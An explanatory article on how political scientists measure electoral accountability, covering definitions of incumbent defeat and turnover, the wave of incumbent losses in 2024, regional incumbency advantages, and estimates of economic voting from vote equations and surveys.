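# Incumbent turnover and economic voting as measures of electoral accountability

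## What it means for voters to hold a government to account

In a representative democracy, citizens choose their rulers at regular elections. Between elections they can criticize, petition and protest, but they cannot give the government legally binding instructions. Manin, Przeworski and Stokes point out in *Democracy, Accountability, and Representation* that these arrangements have barely changed in two centuries. They add that the founders of representative government expected the arrangements to make governments act in the people's interest, but did not know precisely why this would happen. A common explanation is that voters can remove a bad government at the next election.

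Political scientists gauge voters' power to hold governments to account in several ways. They count how often the incumbent, meaning the person, party or coalition in office at the time of an election, loses. They estimate economic voting, which means voting for or against the incumbent according to how the economy has done. They also study clarity of responsibility, or how easily voters can tell which officeholders are responsible for an outcome. Researchers cannot tell from these measures alone whether voters who still remove governments also still have power over what happens in their own lives.

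AI makes the question more pressing because AI systems and the global firms that run them may come to determine more of the jobs, wages and prices by which voters judge governments. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that democratic processes might keep their form but mean less.

### Accountability and leverage

Fearon (1999), in *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, calls A accountable to B if there is an understanding that A must act on B's behalf and if B has the power to reward or punish A for how A does it. In this sense, employees are accountable to their employers, chief executives to their boards, and elected politicians to their electorates. Manin and colleagues' definition also requires that citizens can tell whether a government acts in their interest, and that they keep or remove it accordingly. They distinguish accountability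 from responsiveness, which means adopting the policies that citizens signal they want through polls, protests or votes. A government that ignores the polls and stands for re-election on its results may be accountable without being responsive.

Electoral accountability is voters' ability to reward or punish officeholders for their conduct, and the incentive this gives officeholders. Leverage is how much the prospect of losing office changes what a government does and, as a result, what citizens get.

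A hypothetical town depends on one foreign-owned factory and votes the mayor out whenever the factory lays people off. Every mayor knows this and wants to save the jobs, but the owners follow world demand and ignore the mayor. Both of Fearon's conditions hold, since the mayor has a duty to the town and the town can punish the mayor. (On the stricter definition the town already falls short, because its voters are not telling good mayors from bad ones.) Yet voters have almost no influence over employment. A researcher who had only the election results would see a lively democracy in which mayors have good reason to fear losing office.

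Conversely, voters can have great leverage over a government without ever replacing it. A government may fear the voters so much that it does nearly everything they want, and so wins five elections in a row. Turnover occurs when the incumbent person or party no longer holds the chief executive office after an election, so this government's record would show none.

### Sanctioning and selection

Retrospective voting means judging a government on its record. Theorists have two explanations for why it should improve future government.

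On the sanctioning account, the threat of being voted out gives politicians a reason to work hard. Duch and Stevenson (2005) describe this argument in *Context and the Economic Vote*, and Robert Barro and John Ferejohn put it into formal models. Politicians would rather not exert themselves, and voters cannot see how hard they try, so voters have to base punishment on something they can see, such as the state of the economy. Similarly, an office manager who goes home before the cleaners arrive can motivate them by threatening to end their contract if the floors are dirty in the morning.

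Selection does not depend on a threat of punishment. Voters may treat a bad economy as evidence that the government is incompetent, and look for a better one. Similarly, a patient whose filling falls out after a week finds another dentist because the lost filling is evidence of how good the first one is, not to punish the first one.

How good is that evidence? Duch and Stevenson, who build on a model by Alberto Alesina and Howard Rosenthal, answer that it depends on what else moves the economy. Suppose growth departs from what people expected for two reasons. One is the government's competence. The other is outside shocks, meaning changes that the government did not cause, such as a world recession. A rational voter then multiplies the economic news by a weight between zero and one, which shrinks as outside shocks come to dominate. The simplest formula with this property is

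weight = variance of competence ÷ (variance of competence + variance of outside shocks)

where variance measures how widely a quantity ranges around its average. If the two variances are equal, the voter should count the news at half its face value. If outside shocks have nine times the variance of competence, the voter should count it at a tenth.

A weak link between the economy and the vote therefore means different things under the two accounts. If voting is a sanction, the threat of defeat has weakened and politicians can make less effort. If voting is selection, voters may be sensibly ignoring economic results that are poor evidence of their government's ability. Selection can also benefit citizens even when politicians do not fear defeat, because the next government may be more able than the last. But this benefit also depends on governments being able to affect outcomes, so replacing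 a poor mayor with a brilliant one would not help the factory town.

### The four links that leverage needs

For the prospect of defeat to improve what citizens get, four things have to hold:

1. What the government does affects the outcome (control).
2. Voters notice the outcome and attribute it to the government (attribution).
3. Enough votes shift to remove the government (removal).
4. The prospect of removal changes how the government behaves (anticipation).

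The links in this chain form a loop. Governments change their conduct because they anticipate how voters will judge them, and better conduct benefits citizens only if the government controls the outcome. If any link fails, voters lose their leverage over that outcome, even if the other links hold.

Governments' control over outcomes varies a good deal from place to place. In *Power Reveals*, a dissertation on Danish and comparative evidence, Larsen (2017) argues that no single average makes sense for modern democracies, in contrast to Machiavelli's view that a prince's fate depended roughly equally on his own quality and on luck, with luck perhaps slightly ahead. A British prime minister with a majority in the House of Commons can pass the law that a crisis seems to require, while an American president of the same ability has to bargain with two chambers whose members may want the plan to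 fail. Openness to trade and capital also matters, because even the most skilled manager of an open economy will struggle in a world recession, and an incompetent one will look good in a world boom.

Voters can learn about outcomes more easily than they can work out who caused them. Without studying politics, shoppers see prices rise and workers know whether their neighbors have lost jobs. In *Discounting Accountability*, Stephanopoulos considers the Federal Emergency Management Agency, the US disaster agency, whose head the president can dismiss at will. He asks whether voters punish the president more harshly when the agency botches its response to a disaster than they would if the agency were independent. If they do not, the president's authority over the agency carries no extra electoral risk.

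A government loses office only if its support falls below the threshold for winning. In a two-party contest, a loss of four percentage points would remove a government that won the last election with 52 percent of the vote, but not one that won with 58 percent. Equally angry voters can therefore change the government in one country and only reduce its majority in another.

Accountability also involves anticipation. In their chapter *Elections and Representation*, Manin, Przeworski and Stokes describe governments as choosing policies that they expect citizens to approve of at the next election. They explain that this may fail because politicians have goals of their own, and know and do things that citizens cannot observe or can monitor only with effort. Even when the threat of defeat does change what politicians do, the change may not serve voters. Larsen notes that if voters judge a whole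 term by its last months, politicians have a reason to save their efforts for those months.

Much of the research on voters covers the middle of this chain. Moffett, in a paper on the limits of retrospective voting, organizes the field by a scheme from Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra, who divide the process into observation, evaluation, attribution and manifestation (the vote itself). Voters carry out all four steps, which begin once an outcome exists and end at the ballot box. A well-known kind of skepticism about elections also concerns this part of the chain. *The Purpose and Limits of Electoral Accountability* (2023) presents a dilemma in which voters either do not know how well their rulers have performed, or know and do not vote on it. Attribution fails in the first case and removal in the second. Neither case covers the problem of the factory town, where voters could be fully informed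 and willing to vote on what they know, and still gain nothing by it.

The three standard measures have the same limits, since none directly observes control or anticipation, the links that distinguish accountability from leverage. A defeat rate, the share of elections in a given set that end in turnover, measures removal. Economic voting also measures removal, but in finer detail, by estimating how many votes shift when the economy changes. Clarity of responsibility bears on attribution. Larsen uses that term interchangeably with governments' power over outcomes, which would bring it nearer to control, but the two can differ. In a recession, a single party with a solid majority in a small trading country is easy to blame but may be able to do very little. Larsen treats retrospective voting as an imperfect indicator of accountability, never as sufficient proof of it.

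### Missed changes and false alarms

An indicator is something people can observe or count that stands in for something they cannot. A smoke alarm, for example, detects particles in the air rather than fire itself, so it can stay silent while a fire smolders behind a wall, or go off over burnt toast. Indicators of voters' leverage can fail in the same two ways, by missing a change that has happened or showing one that has not.

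The defeat rate can stay the same even when governing well comes to matter much less for re-election. Suppose that half of all governments are well run and add one point to growth, while the other half are badly run and subtract one point. Luck adds or subtracts up to half a point, with every value equally likely, and voters remove the government whenever growth falls below its normal level. Every good government then survives, every bad one falls, and the defeat rate is 50 percent. Now suppose the country becomes more exposed to the world economy, so that luck adds or subtracts up to ten points. Good governments win re-election 55 percent of the time and bad ones 45 percent, so the defeat rate is still 50 percent. A measure of economic voting would not change either, because voters respond to growth exactly as they did before. But good governments, which used to be certain of re-election,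 are now only ten percentage points more likely to win it than bad ones.

Voters who followed the selection formula would notice the difference and give the economy less weight, so measured economic voting would fall. Whether a loss of control shows up in the data therefore depends partly on whether real voters discount for luck, which is an empirical question.

Scholars of democracy have already argued over both kinds of error. In *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng argue that measures of electoral competition have not declined over the past decade, and note that none of their critics disputes this. They suspect that the decline in country experts' ratings is partly a false alarm caused by the experts' growing pessimism. In *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues looked for such pessimism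 in V-Dem, a large project that collects expert ratings. Fewer than 1.4 percent of the experts had changed their earlier scores on the items examined, and those who had were not consistently more pessimistic. The team includes the director of the V-Dem Institute, so it has a stake in the answer, and it concedes that it cannot entirely rule out a shift in the experts' mood.

Its more general argument does not depend on that test. An indicator is objective if different observers agree on it, but it can still be inaccurate. Anyone can check whether a country has "democratic" in its name, and by that measure North Korea is a democracy. An indicator can also become less accurate over time. Some tests for electoral fraud look for suspicious patterns in the digits of reported results, and once researchers discuss a pattern in public, officials who cheat can learn to avoid it. Knutsen and colleagues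 found that Little and Meng's index of objective indicators had a correlation of 0.56 with V-Dem's index of electoral democracy among the less democratic cases, but only 0.16 among the more democratic ones. This dispute is about the health of democratic institutions rather than leverage over outcomes, but a defeat rate is objective in the same sense. Two researchers will nearly always agree on whether a government lost, even if losing no longer means what it did thirty years ago.

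Weak economic voting can also wrongly suggest a loss of accountability. *Motivated Reasoning and Democratic Accountability* (Little, Schnakenberg and Turner 2021) models voters who lean toward the conclusions they would like to reach. In the model, such reasoning always weakens the relationship between a government's performance and its vote share, but the weaker relationship does not imply that accountability has suffered. For example, if committed partisans on both sides stop reacting to the economy, the total vote moves less, but a small group of undecided voters may still choose the winner, and a government that wants to stay in office still has to satisfy them.

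A falling defeat rate is also hard to interpret. Incumbents may be winning more often because they have changed the rules in their favor, because global economic conditions have helped them, or because they have become better at giving voters what they want.

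## How often governments are voted out

In June 2024 Narendra Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) lost its majority in India's parliament, but Modi stayed on as prime minister with the help of allied parties. This was not turnover, because the same party still held the chief executive's post. It would still count as a defeat in many of the best-known figures on defeated incumbents, which include any loss of seats or votes. Defeat rates therefore differ widely depending on how defeat is defined.

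### Rules for counting defeats

The largest recent study is *Electoral Turnovers* by the economists Marx, Pons and Rollet (2025), who mainly aimed to estimate how a change of government affects a country's later performance. They identified an incumbent in 2,488 national elections (1,817 parliamentary and 671 presidential) in 201 countries and territories between 1946 and 2018.

They define an electoral turnover as the incumbent's defeat at the polls. In a presidential election, the incumbent is whoever held executive power for at least 365 days in the two years before the vote, so a caretaker who has served for three months does not qualify. In a parliamentary election, the incumbent is the party that won the most seats in the previous election, and it is defeated if it does not win the most seats again. Parties that join forces before the election count as one, but parties that form a coalition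 afterward count separately because the results influence which coalitions form.

An executive turnover, by contrast, requires a new party to lead the government, which is closer to the ordinary meaning of turnover. Marx and colleagues do not count one if the same person or party leads the executive before and after the election, or if the old leading party did not compete and supported the new one.

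The two definitions usually agree. In Canada in 1993, the governing Progressive Conservatives fell to fifth place, with 0.7 percent of the seats, and the Liberals took over. But an earlier version of *Electoral Turnovers* (Marx, Pons and Rollet 2023) also describes cases where the definitions conflict. In Denmark in 2011, the governing party, Venstre, again won the most seats, with 26.3 percent against 24.6 percent for the Social Democrats, yet the Social Democrats' leader became prime minister. Iceland's Independence Party came first in 1946 and 1949, but the prime minister was a Social Democrat before the 1949 election and an Independence politician after it. The 2011 Danish election and the 1949 Icelandic election each changed the government without an electoral turnover.

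A party can also lose first place and keep the government by finding new partners. Marx and colleagues studied parliamentary elections that lead to the choice of an executive, comparing those in which the challenger finished just ahead of the incumbent with those in which it finished just behind. A change of executive was 38 percentage points more likely when the challenger finished just ahead. This is a large effect, but many incumbents that narrowly lost first place still stayed in power.

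Several elections in 2024 show how much the rule matters. *Global Elections in 2024* (Wike, Fagan and Clancy 2024), a Pew Research Center review, separates incumbents who lost power from those who kept it after a serious setback. In South Africa, the African National Congress lost its majority for the first time since the end of apartheid and had to share power. Japan's Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) and its coalition partner lost their joint majority, but the LDP's leader remained prime minister.

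| Election in 2024 | New party in the top post | Main governing party lost its majority | Main governing party lost seats or votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| India | No | Yes | Yes |
| Japan | No | Yes | Yes |
| South Africa | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mexico | No | No | No |

The defeat rate in these five elections is 20 percent if defeat means losing the top post, and 80 percent if it means losing a majority, seats or votes.

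Term limits create another problem for counts that follow individual leaders. Mexican presidents can serve only one term, so such a count would show a new president at every presidential election, however satisfied the voters were. Claudia Sheinbaum, for example, won the election to succeed Andrés Manuel López Obrador, who was from the same party. In the 39.4 percent of presidential elections in their study where the leader was not running, Marx and colleagues followed the candidate of the leader's party instead.

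South Korea is harder to classify. In April 2024 the opposition Democratic Party won a majority in the National Assembly, and Wike and colleagues list the result among the year's losses for incumbents. It was a rebuke to President Yoon Suk Yeol, though his own post was not at stake. But the Democratic Party had also won the most seats at the previous parliamentary election, in 2020, so under Marx and colleagues' parliamentary rule it was the incumbent, and the 2024 result was an incumbent win. The presidency is likewise not at stake in US midterm elections, such as those of November 2026, so they can bring an electoral turnover in the House of Representatives but never an executive one.

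In countries with coalition governments, an election may remove some governing parties and leave others in office. *The Global Incumbency Advantage* (Descamps, Marx and colleagues, 2026) uses Germany as an example. The Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) won the 2017 election and formed a coalition with the Social Democrats (SPD). In 2021 the SPD won and took the chancellorship, and the Christian Democrats went into opposition. In 2025 the Christian Democrats won the chancellorship back, and the SPD stayed in government as the junior partner. The 2021 and 2025 elections each changed the chancellor's party and removed at least one party from government, but the SPD was in government throughout.

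Coalitions also change between elections. *Dying, surviving death, and reincarnating* (Pedrazzani and Zucchini, 2024) distinguishes governments that give way to a different mix of parties from those that are "reborn" with almost the same ministers. A defeat rate omits both, because voters did not directly cause the change. It also omits the fall of Michel Barnier's government in France, which parliament voted out in December 2024 after three months. President Emmanuel Macron stayed in office.

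Labour took office in Britain under Keir Starmer in July 2024, and Andy Burnham, also of Labour, has since succeeded him as prime minister. Horowitz, Hoff and Milanovic (2009) would call this leadership turnover, a change of rulers, as distinct from ideological turnover, a change in the rulers' ideology. Burnham's succession does not add to the defeat rate because the governing party stayed the same. But a party may replace an unpopular leader because it expects voters to punish it at the next election, so a defeat rate can miss some of voters' influence.

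### The record since 1946

Voting governments out is a fairly recent practice in most of the world. *Peaceful transitions of power have been rare in modern states* (Przeworski, 2014) examined more than 3,000 elections since 1788 and found that governments seldom changed hands peacefully through elections. But after a country's first such transfer, the practice often became established.

In the postwar data of Marx and colleagues, the share of elections that produced a turnover was lowest in the 1960s. It has risen sharply since the early 1990s, to around 40 percent in recent years, but the incumbent side still wins more often than it loses.

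This trend does not show that voters in any given country have become harder to please. The data cover elections under all kinds of regime, about 41 percent of them in autocracies. Democracies account for 84 percent of the closest elections, those with a margin of five points or less. The worldwide rate would therefore rise if more countries began to hold real contests, even if voters in the older democracies behaved as before. The sample also leaves out elections in which the incumbent ran unopposed. Including them would lower the rate, probably most in the decades and regions with the most one-party states.

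Turnover rates vary widely between groups of countries. Dix found in *Incumbency and Electoral Turnover in Latin America* that when countries in the region held successive free elections, turnover tended to occur at almost every opportunity. Freedom House, a US organization that rates countries' political rights and civil liberties, reports that incumbents kept power in about three-quarters of the 2024 elections in countries it rates Partly Free and were certain to win in countries it rates Not Free.

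In Western democracies, the rate has recently been far above the worldwide average of 40 percent. *Since the pandemic, incumbents have been ousted in 40 of 54 elections* (Rising, Lawless and Riccardi, 2024) reports a count by the Harvard political scientist Steven Levitsky, who found that voters removed the incumbent in 74 percent of these countries' elections from 2020 to late 2024. The two figures are not directly comparable, because only slightly more than half of the parliamentary elections in Marx and colleagues' worldwide sample lead to the choice of an executive.

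### The losses of 2024

The most widely quoted finding about 2024 concerns governing parties' vote shares rather than their removal from office. The *Financial Times* used ParlGov, a research database on parliaments and governments, to compare these shares with those at the previous election. *Comparative Incumbencies* (Taylor) quotes a November 2024 passage in which the newspaper reported that incumbents had lost vote share in all ten of the major countries in the database that had voted by then. *What the 'Year of Democracy' Taught Us* (Goddard 2024) reports that the count had reached 12 out of 12 developed Western countries by the end of the year. The newspaper said that this had never happened before in almost 120 years of records.

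That comparison left out years in which fewer than five countries held elections. This is reasonable, because when few countries vote, all the governing parties could easily lose votes by chance. If each governing party had a 70 percent chance of losing votes, independently of the others, all of them would lose votes in about a third of the years with three elections, but in only 1.4 percent of the years with twelve. Losses by all twelve are therefore unlikely to be a coincidence, and suggest that something was hurting all these governments at once.

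The polling site 538, then part of ABC News, made a broader count. It included poorer countries and treated any country that scored at least 5 out of 10 on the Democracy Index as a democracy. According to the US broadcaster VOA, 538 found that the incumbent party lost seats or vote share in more than 80 percent of democracies. Losing either was enough, so a party that gained votes but lost a single seat counted as a loss. India, Japan and South Africa all counted as losses, although their governing parties kept the top post.

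The size of the losses varied too. The Conservatives' vote share in Britain fell by almost 20 points compared with 2019, and they lost power. The US Democrats lost less of their vote than most other incumbent parties, as Taylor notes, but they still lost the presidency.

Most accounts of why so many governments did badly at once begin with rising prices. In a 2024 Pew survey of 34 countries, a median of 64 percent of adults said their national economy was in bad shape, and more than 70 percent said so in France, Japan, South Africa, South Korea and Britain. The *Financial Times* argued that voters do not distinguish between what their leaders control and what comes from abroad, and that they punished whoever was in charge when inflation hit. The Christian Science Monitor's *‘Bonfire of the incumbents’ unseats governments worldwide in 2024* also attributes much of the discontent to the world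 economy.

The results fit this explanation. Governments of the left and right both did badly, which a shift in ideology can hardly explain. Mexico, where the governing party won easily, was also one of the few countries where people told Pew they were satisfied with the economy. But one exception is weak evidence, and other causes were at work in the same period. Rob Ford, a political scientist at the University of Manchester, told Rising and colleagues that illness and disruption to school and work might have made people unhappier everywhere, which he called "a kind of electoral long COVID."

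Pew's surveys also show discontent that may outlast inflation. Across 31 countries in 2024, a median of 54 percent of adults were dissatisfied with how democracy was working. Many people in Pew's surveys say that elected officials do not care what people like them think, or that no party represents their views well. If such feelings were the main reason governments lost elections, governments should have kept losing after prices steadied.

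### After 2024

Some governments lost in the next two years, but others won. Germany's SPD lost the chancellorship in February 2025. Canada's Liberals replaced Justin Trudeau with Mark Carney in March and won the election in April, and Australia's Labor government won a larger majority in May. The Liberals and Labor both increased their share of the vote. Norway's Labour prime minister stayed in office after an election that September.

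In Japan, the LDP recovered from its 2024 setback and won a landslide in February 2026 under a new leader, Sanae Takaichi. Two months later, Hungarian voters removed Viktor Orbán after 16 years in power. These six elections are too small and incomplete a sample to give a defeat rate for the period, but they show that incumbents can still win in rich democracies. In 2024, Paul Nadeau, a professor at Temple University in Tokyo, suggested to Rising and colleagues that the mood had perhaps "always been anti-incumbent." The results in Canada, Australia and Norway are evidence against the strongest version of that idea.

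### The normal cost of governing

Governing parties usually lose some support even in an uneventful term, a loss political scientists call the cost of governing, or the cost of ruling. The Signal (2025) puts the average loss in developed countries in 2024 at about 7 percent, a record and more than double the usual figure. At least half of that loss was therefore beyond the normal cost of governing.

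A small, regular loss of votes in office can produce frequent turnover. Suppose two parties compete, and one wins with 52 percent of the vote. If each government loses three percentage points during its term, this one gets 49 percent at the next election and is defeated. Its successor starts with 51 percent, falls to 48, and is defeated too. The defeat rate would be 100 percent, even though no government had done anything unusual.

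One reason to expect such a loss is that governing means choosing between groups of supporters, and those who lose out may leave. Leaders may also tire or become complacent, which Marx and colleagues call by the French phrase *l'usure du pouvoir*, the erosion of power. Part of the loss may be purely statistical. A party usually enters government after an unusually good election, so its next result is likely to be more ordinary, whether or not it has governed well.

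Researchers can get around this last problem by comparing parties that barely won with parties that barely lost. The two groups were almost equally popular on election day, so if the narrow winners do better or worse later, the likely reason is that they held office. The difference is called the incumbency advantage, or the incumbency disadvantage if it is negative.

### Where holding office hurts

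Descamps and colleagues gathered 94 such estimates from 58 studies of local offices and individual parliamentary seats in 29 countries, and made their own estimates for national elections since 1945. For the local offices and seats, they measured how winning an election changes a party's chance of winning the next one. For national elections, they measured how winning changes a party's chance of being in power six months after its term was due to end, which also counts leaders who stay on by postponing or canceling an election.

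| Group of countries | Effect of a narrow win, local offices and seats (percentage points) | Effect of a narrow win, national elections (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and North America | +26 | +26 |
| Africa | −6 | +42 |
| Latin America | −6 | −10 (not statistically significant) |
| OECD members (mostly rich democracies) | +14 | +19 |

The largest national disadvantage is in Asia and Oceania, where a narrow win reduces a party's chance of being in power after its term by 17 percentage points. Descamps and colleagues report that this reduction equals 37 percent of the runner-up's chance, which implies that the narrow loser has about a 46 percent chance of being in power then and the narrow winner about 29 percent. Worldwide, narrow winners have a modest advantage of 10 points, which fades within a few years. Most regional advantages and disadvantages have shrunk since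 1990.

Corruption is the best-supported explanation for why being in office loses a party votes in local elections in some poorer democracies. Across countries, the correlation between corruption and the local incumbency advantage is −0.74, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. If voters believe that nearly all politicians steal, they have little reason to keep the one they have. Officeholders who expect to lose whatever they do may then take what they can, and politics may attract more people who plan to do the same. The voters' low expectations would then be correct, and frequent defeats would not improve officeholders' conduct. The correlation cannot prove that this cycle exists, because corrupt countries also tend to be poorer and less democratic.

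### Reading a high or a low rate

A defeat rate combines two things that matter separately, which are how many governments perform badly and how much performance affects a government's risk of defeat. If governments are either good or bad, then

defeat rate = (share of good governments × their risk of defeat) + (share of bad governments × their risk of defeat)

Suppose half of all governments are good, and voters remove 10 percent of the good ones and 70 percent of the bad ones. The defeat rate is 40 percent, just as it would be if they removed 40 percent of both kinds. Ford compares voters who punish good and bad governments alike to a "hanging judge", and asks why governments would then try to behave well, since it takes more effort and does not keep them in office.

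If voters still remove 10 percent of good governments and 70 percent of bad ones, but nine governments in ten are good, the defeat rate falls to 16 percent because fewer governments are bad. In *When Do Autocratizing Incumbents Lose Elections?*, Hern and Jacob studied 105 elections between 1995 and 2024 in which an incumbent who was eroding democracy, or that incumbent's party, sought re-election. Voters defeated 22 of 54 (41 percent) in countries that were still democracies and 8 of 51 (16 percent) in countries that had become autocracies. The 16 percent rate in autocracies has a worse explanation than the same rate in the example, because rulers who can bar opponents or control the courts may win whether or not voters are satisfied.

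Defeat rates count only elections that take place, so they largely miss some of the most powerful incumbents, who avoid elections altogether. In the least democratic countries that Descamps and colleagues studied, 17 percent of national elections were followed by a late election or none at all, compared with 2 percent in the most democratic countries.

Descamps and colleagues find that incumbents' national advantage is largest in both the most and the least democratic countries. Winners in established democracies stay in power mainly by winning free and fair elections again, while those in autocracies stay mainly because no free and fair election follows.

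## How strongly the economy moves votes

In a defeat rate, a loss by a thousand votes counts the same as a loss by five million, and the rate does not show why either government lost. Research on economic voting offers a finer measure, the economic-vote coefficient b, which is the estimated change in the incumbent's vote for a one-unit change in an economic indicator.

### Whose economy, and when

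Voters can judge a government by the national economy (sociotropic voting) or by their own finances (pocketbook voting). A nurse with a secure job who turns against the government because unemployment is rising is a sociotropic voter. National figures may be better evidence of the government's competence than one person's pay, so sociotropic voting need not be altruistic. Voters can also consider what they expect in the future (prospective voting), as well as past performance.

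Budi (2024), in *How Should Individual-Level Economic Voting Studies Measure Perceptions?*, combined 100 estimates from 32 journal articles to find out which kind of economic judgment best predicts votes. The table converts the average effects into percentages. It shows how likely a voter who starts with a 50 percent chance of backing the incumbent is to do so after their view of the economy improves by one step.

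| What the voter judges | Past performance | Expected performance |
|---|---|---|
| National economy | 57 percent | 54 percent |
| Own finances | 54 percent | 51 percent |

Views of the recent national economy have the largest effect on votes and are the most consistent predictor. Of the estimates of their effect, 86 percent were statistically significant, compared with 43 percent for people's views of their own past finances. But the table's ranking is approximate, because the margins of error for the three larger effects overlap. Some surveys also offer two answers and others five, so a step from one answer to the next is not always the same size.

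Researchers also have to choose an economic indicator, and none has become standard. Unemployment mainly harms a minority of people, while inflation raises costs for nearly everyone. Growth may also be strong when inflation is high.

### The vote equation

The oldest method compares the results of many elections. In its simplest form, the equation is

V = a + b × growth + controls

where V is the incumbent's percentage of the vote and a is the percentage the incumbent would get if growth and all the controls were zero. The controls are other influences on the vote, such as how long the party has governed. Researchers enter the results of past elections and calculate the values of a and b that fit them best.

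Ray Fair, an economist at Yale, first published an equation of this kind for US presidential elections in 1978. In the version on a forecasting site, PollyVote's *Fair’s presidential vote equation*, the coefficient for growth is 0.673. Suppose that growth per person in an election year is −1 percent instead of 2 percent, a difference of three points. Then

change in V = 0.673 × (−3) = −2.0 percentage points

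If 150 million people vote for the two main parties, the incumbent party loses about 3 million votes. Fair counts only those two parties, so the other party gains the same 3 million, and the gap between them changes by 6 million.

Fair measures growth over the first three quarters of the election year. He also uses the number of strong-growth quarters (above 3.2 percent at an annual rate) and average inflation, both over the 15 quarters before the election. Each strong-growth quarter adds 0.792 points to the incumbent party's vote share, and each percentage point of average inflation subtracts 0.721.

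In 2024 growth helped the Democrats but inflation hurt them. Fair predicted they would get 49.5 percent of the two-party vote, and they got 49.3. By the coefficients PollyVote gives, they would have reached 50 percent if average inflation had been one point lower.

One close prediction proves little, however. The equation's standard error is about 3 points, so Fair was partly lucky to miss by only 0.2. The blog Conversable Economist (2016) explains that Fair chose the indicators because they fit the results of elections since 1916 reasonably well in a simple equation. Fair has to estimate eight numbers from only 28 presidential elections, those from 1916 to 2024, so some of the fit may be coincidence.

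Studies of several countries can use more elections. *Divided We Fall* (2009) covers 145 elections in 17 parliamentary democracies between 1965 and 1997, and uses unemployment instead of growth. It examines the change in the governing parties' share of the vote since the previous election. It controls for their previous share, because a party that won 50 percent has more votes to lose than one that won 15 percent. It also controls for the swing that brought the governing parties to power, their time in office and the electoral system.

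Controlling for some variables can hide part of the economy's effect. Lewis-Beck and Tien forecast US midterm elections using the president's approval rating and the change in people's disposable income, according to the University of Michigan's CPS Blog. If rising incomes also make the president more popular, the coefficient on approval includes part of their effect, and the coefficient on income understates the economy's effect.

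### Estimates from surveys

Duch and Stevenson used surveys in which each respondent reported both a view of the economy and a vote, because election results do not show which voters changed sides. They reviewed more than 300 surveys and kept the 163 with comparable questions. These covered 18 democracies in Western Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand from 1979 to 2001. Each survey included a question on whether the national economy had recently improved, stayed the same or worsened.

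Their method has four steps:

1. For each survey, estimate how people's views of the economy are related to their probability of voting for the chief executive's party, after allowing for influences such as religion, class, ideology and party loyalty.
2. Use this estimate to calculate each respondent's probability of voting for that party.
3. Calculate the probability again as if the respondent's view of the economy were one category worse, leaving it unchanged for anyone who already gave the worst answer.
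4. Average the differences over all the respondents.

A worse view of the economy moves wavering voters more than loyal supporters. Duch and Stevenson pooled 146 of the surveys, with more than 147,000 respondents, and found that the odds of voting for the chief executive's party were about 43 percent lower among people who thought the economy had worsened than among similar people who thought it had stayed the same. This means a 36 percent chance of voting for the party instead of 50 percent for a wavering voter, and 92 percent instead of 95 percent for a loyal supporter.

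In the survey-by-survey estimates, the chief executive's party lost about 5 percentage points on average when views of the economy worsened by one category. Most estimates lay between a loss of 15 points and a gain of 8, and about 80 percent were losses. Duch and Stevenson also found that the party gained as much when views improved as it lost when they worsened.

The 5-point figure assumes that a downturn worsens the view of every voter whose view can worsen. If a mild downturn changed the minds of only two voters in five, the loss would be nearer 2 points. The figure is also not comparable with Fair's 0.673, which measures how votes respond to growth itself rather than to opinions about the economy.

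### Why the coefficient varies

Duch and Stevenson found strong economic voting in Britain, Ireland, New Zealand, Spain and US presidential elections, but almost none in Italy, Belgium and US congressional elections. This variation helps to explain why earlier studies disagreed. As they recount, one analysis of 27 elections found an economic vote, while another of 197 elections found a very weak effect at best. A single coefficient for many countries averages strong and weak effects together.

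Political institutions are part of the explanation. Voters respond less to the economy when several parties share power, and Duch and Stevenson (2008) use the selection account to explain why.

The effect of the economy also depends on the office. Americans who vote for the president and the House of Representatives on the same day do so in the same economy, but Fair's growth coefficient for House elections was only 0.372, as Conversable Economist reported it in 2016. If growth fell by three points, the president's party would lose about 1.1 points in the House vote, roughly half its loss in the presidential vote.

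Dissatisfied voters also need someone else to vote for. *Divided We Fall* finds that a poor economy hurts governing parties more when the opposition is united than when it consists of several parties of similar size. Its main example is Japan in 2003, where the two largest opposition parties merged shortly before an election. The merged party rose from 137 seats to 177. But the governing Liberal Democrats lost only ten seats, while two small left-wing parties lost 23 between them, so the merger may have done more to combine opposition votes than to take votes from the government.

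Institutions and party systems usually change slowly, but economic voting can change fast. Duch and Stevenson's estimate for Britain was near 20 points for much of the 1980s and closer to 5 in the 1990s. Their estimate for Belgium was almost zero in the early 1980s, large later in that decade, and almost zero again for much of the 1990s. So b must also depend on something that varies from one election to the next, such as how much voters think recent growth reflects the government's competence, or whether another issue dominates the campaign.

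### The trend since the 1970s

Scholars have given reasons to expect economic voting both to rise and to fall. As class and party loyalties weakened in Western Europe, more voters became free to judge governments on results. But voters may also have come to think that national governments have less control over the economy.

In the longest series of surveys, Dassonneville and Lewis-Beck found no significant trend in economic voting over 40 years. They used national election surveys from Western European countries, beginning in the early 1970s, with almost 80,000 respondents. *Economic matters* (Okolikj and Lewis-Beck, 2025) summarizes their work.

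Okolikj and Lewis-Beck examined European Parliament elections, which many voters use to judge their national government. In the six founding members of the European Union, they compared people who thought their country's economy had become "a lot better" with people who thought it had become "a lot worse". The two groups' probabilities of voting for a governing party differed by 41 percentage points in 2004 and 2009, 37 in 2014, 35 in 2019 and 33 in 2024. The gap has narrowed at each election since 2009, by about a fifth in total, but five elections are too few to tell whether this is a trend. Okolikj and Lewis-Beck describe the pattern as stability, and the economy clearly still mattered in 2024.

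The evidence for a decline is stronger in the United States, where the parties have moved further apart. Ellis and Ura (2025) updated a model of presidential elections since 1952 in which growth has less effect on the vote when polarization is high. According to ICPSR's *Political polarization weakens the link between the economy and voting*, Robert Embree found that growth in a state affected its presidential vote, but less so where politics was more polarized. One likely reason is that fewer people in polarized electorates are willing to switch parties. Schaffner and Soler, in *Pocketbook Voting in a Polarized Era*, found that between 2020 and 2024 partisans mostly stayed loyal whatever their finances, except when they were suffering most.

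### When votes shape opinions

Surveys may overstate economic voting because people's politics influence how they see the economy. Suppose that nobody votes on the economy. Half the voters support the government, and 80 percent of them say the economy is improving, out of loyalty. The other half oppose it, and only 20 percent of them say the economy is improving. Among the people who say the economy is improving, 80 percent will then vote for the government, compared with 20 percent of everyone else. A researcher who did not know about the loyalties would mistake this 60-point gap for economic voting.

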